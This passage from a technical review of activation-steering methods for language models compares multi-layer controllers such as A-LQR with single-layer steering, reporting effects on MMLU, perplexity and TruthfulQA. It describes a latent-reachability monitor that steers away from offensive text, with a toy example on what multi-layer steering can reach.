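A-LQR changed MMLU accuracy by about one point or less in all four models. Its main drawback was less fluent text, as measured by perplexity (how poorly another model predicts the text, so lower is better). Perplexity rose from 8.95 to 12.26 in Gemma-2-2B and from 6.74 to 8.35 in Llama-3-8B, but only from 8.61 to 8.83 in Qwen-2.5-32B. Setpoint-PID did nearly as well in Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest of the four, so most of the benefit there didn't depend on planning with Jacobians.

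Making answers more truthful had a larger side effect. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truth and informativeness in Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 55.3 to 84.7, while MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. In the 14-billion-parameter version, MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. Skifstad and colleagues tuned all the methods for the target behavior and the variety of the text, not for MMLU, so a weaker setting might have kept more of the model's knowledge. The tables also include no single-layer version of A-LQR, so we can't tell from them how much of its success comes from acting at every layer.

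### Acting before the text goes wrong

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) plan ahead over generated tokens instead of layers. Their state is the latest token's activation at layer 20, the only layer where they intervene. They borrow the idea of a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will fail within a given time whatever the controller does. For a car approaching a wall, the tube contains the positions and speeds at which braking can no longer prevent a crash.

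For a language model, failure here means offensive text. Karnik and Bansal train a small network to estimate the worst safety score that the rest of the answer will reach:

V(h(t)) = lowest value of ℓ from token t to the end

where ℓ is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text is offensive. A negative V predicts failure. When V falls below a threshold, the controller tries random vectors up to a maximum length and adds the one for which V is highest. Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

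Across five models, the method made 54% to 85% of answers inoffensive on prompts that had produced offensive answers without steering. The answers also became less related to the prompts. For Llama2-7b, the similarity between prompt and answer was 0.52, compared with 0.61 under an older method that made far fewer answers safe. In the same model, the monitor detected 98% of offensive answers but also wrongly flagged 25% of the others.

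Karnik and Bansal train V on answers written without steering, so it predicts where the model is heading if nobody intervenes. The learned set therefore differs from a true backward reachable tube, which contains only states from which no controller could avoid failure. If an added vector leads to an inoffensive answer, the starting state was not in the true tube. A true tube would show when it is too late to intervene, but computing one would require ruling out every allowed vector at every remaining token.

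### Do several layers reach more than one?

Suppose the goal is to steer a single next token, and the vectors can be chosen separately for each prompt with no limit on their size. If all the vectors are added at the last position, steering at several layers doesn't make any more tokens reachable than steering at the highest of those layers, because by the nesting argument one vector there can reproduce their combined effect. Under these conditions, the only advantage A-LQR can offer is reaching a token with smaller vectors.

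Adding constant vectors at several layers can reach rules that adding one at any single layer cannot. In the earlier example, a layer computes z = xm and the model answers "yes" if z is positive. This time, x is −1, 1 or 3, depending on the prompt. The controller can add one constant to m before the multiplication and another to z after it.

| x | Unchanged | Add −2 to m | Add 2 to z | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
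| −1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |

Neither constant can produce the last column alone, whatever its size. With a change to m only, the prompts with x = 1 and x = 3 always get the same answer. With a change to z only, a "yes" at x = 1 guarantees a "yes" at x = 3. (If the controller could also change x, it could reach the last column from the early layer alone.)

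Feedback also extends reach because the added vector depends on the activation. Cai and colleagues found that this helped near the output, where constant vectors had failed. But LiSeCo and A-LQR use only a small part of this flexibility, since they pull every prompt toward the same range or target reading. This suits a goal such as less toxic text, but not one that requires different answers to different prompts.

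Under a size budget, the comparison between steering at one layer and at several depends on how the budget counts the pushes. If each layer has its own equal budget, eight layers allow eight times as much total push as one. If the budget limits the sum of the lengths and all eight layers are equally sensitive, spreading the push has no first-order advantage. LiSeCo and A-LQR penalize the sum of the squared lengths, so one push of length 8 has a penalty of 64, while eight pushes of length 1 have a total penalty of 8. Because this penalty already favors spreading, only tests of the generated text and the model's other abilities can show whether spreading does less harm.

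The steering experiments are mostly consistent with the idea that steering at several layers reduces the strength needed to reach a behavior. Adding joy vectors at four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni had a larger effect than adding one, but the total steering strength was also greater. In the story experiment, a better vector worked at a single layer. A direct test would use an optimizer to search for constant vectors at each layer alone and at several layers together, with the same total steering strength and number of trainable values. Steering at several layers would appear to have greater reach if that search repeatedly found rules that the single-layer searches missed.
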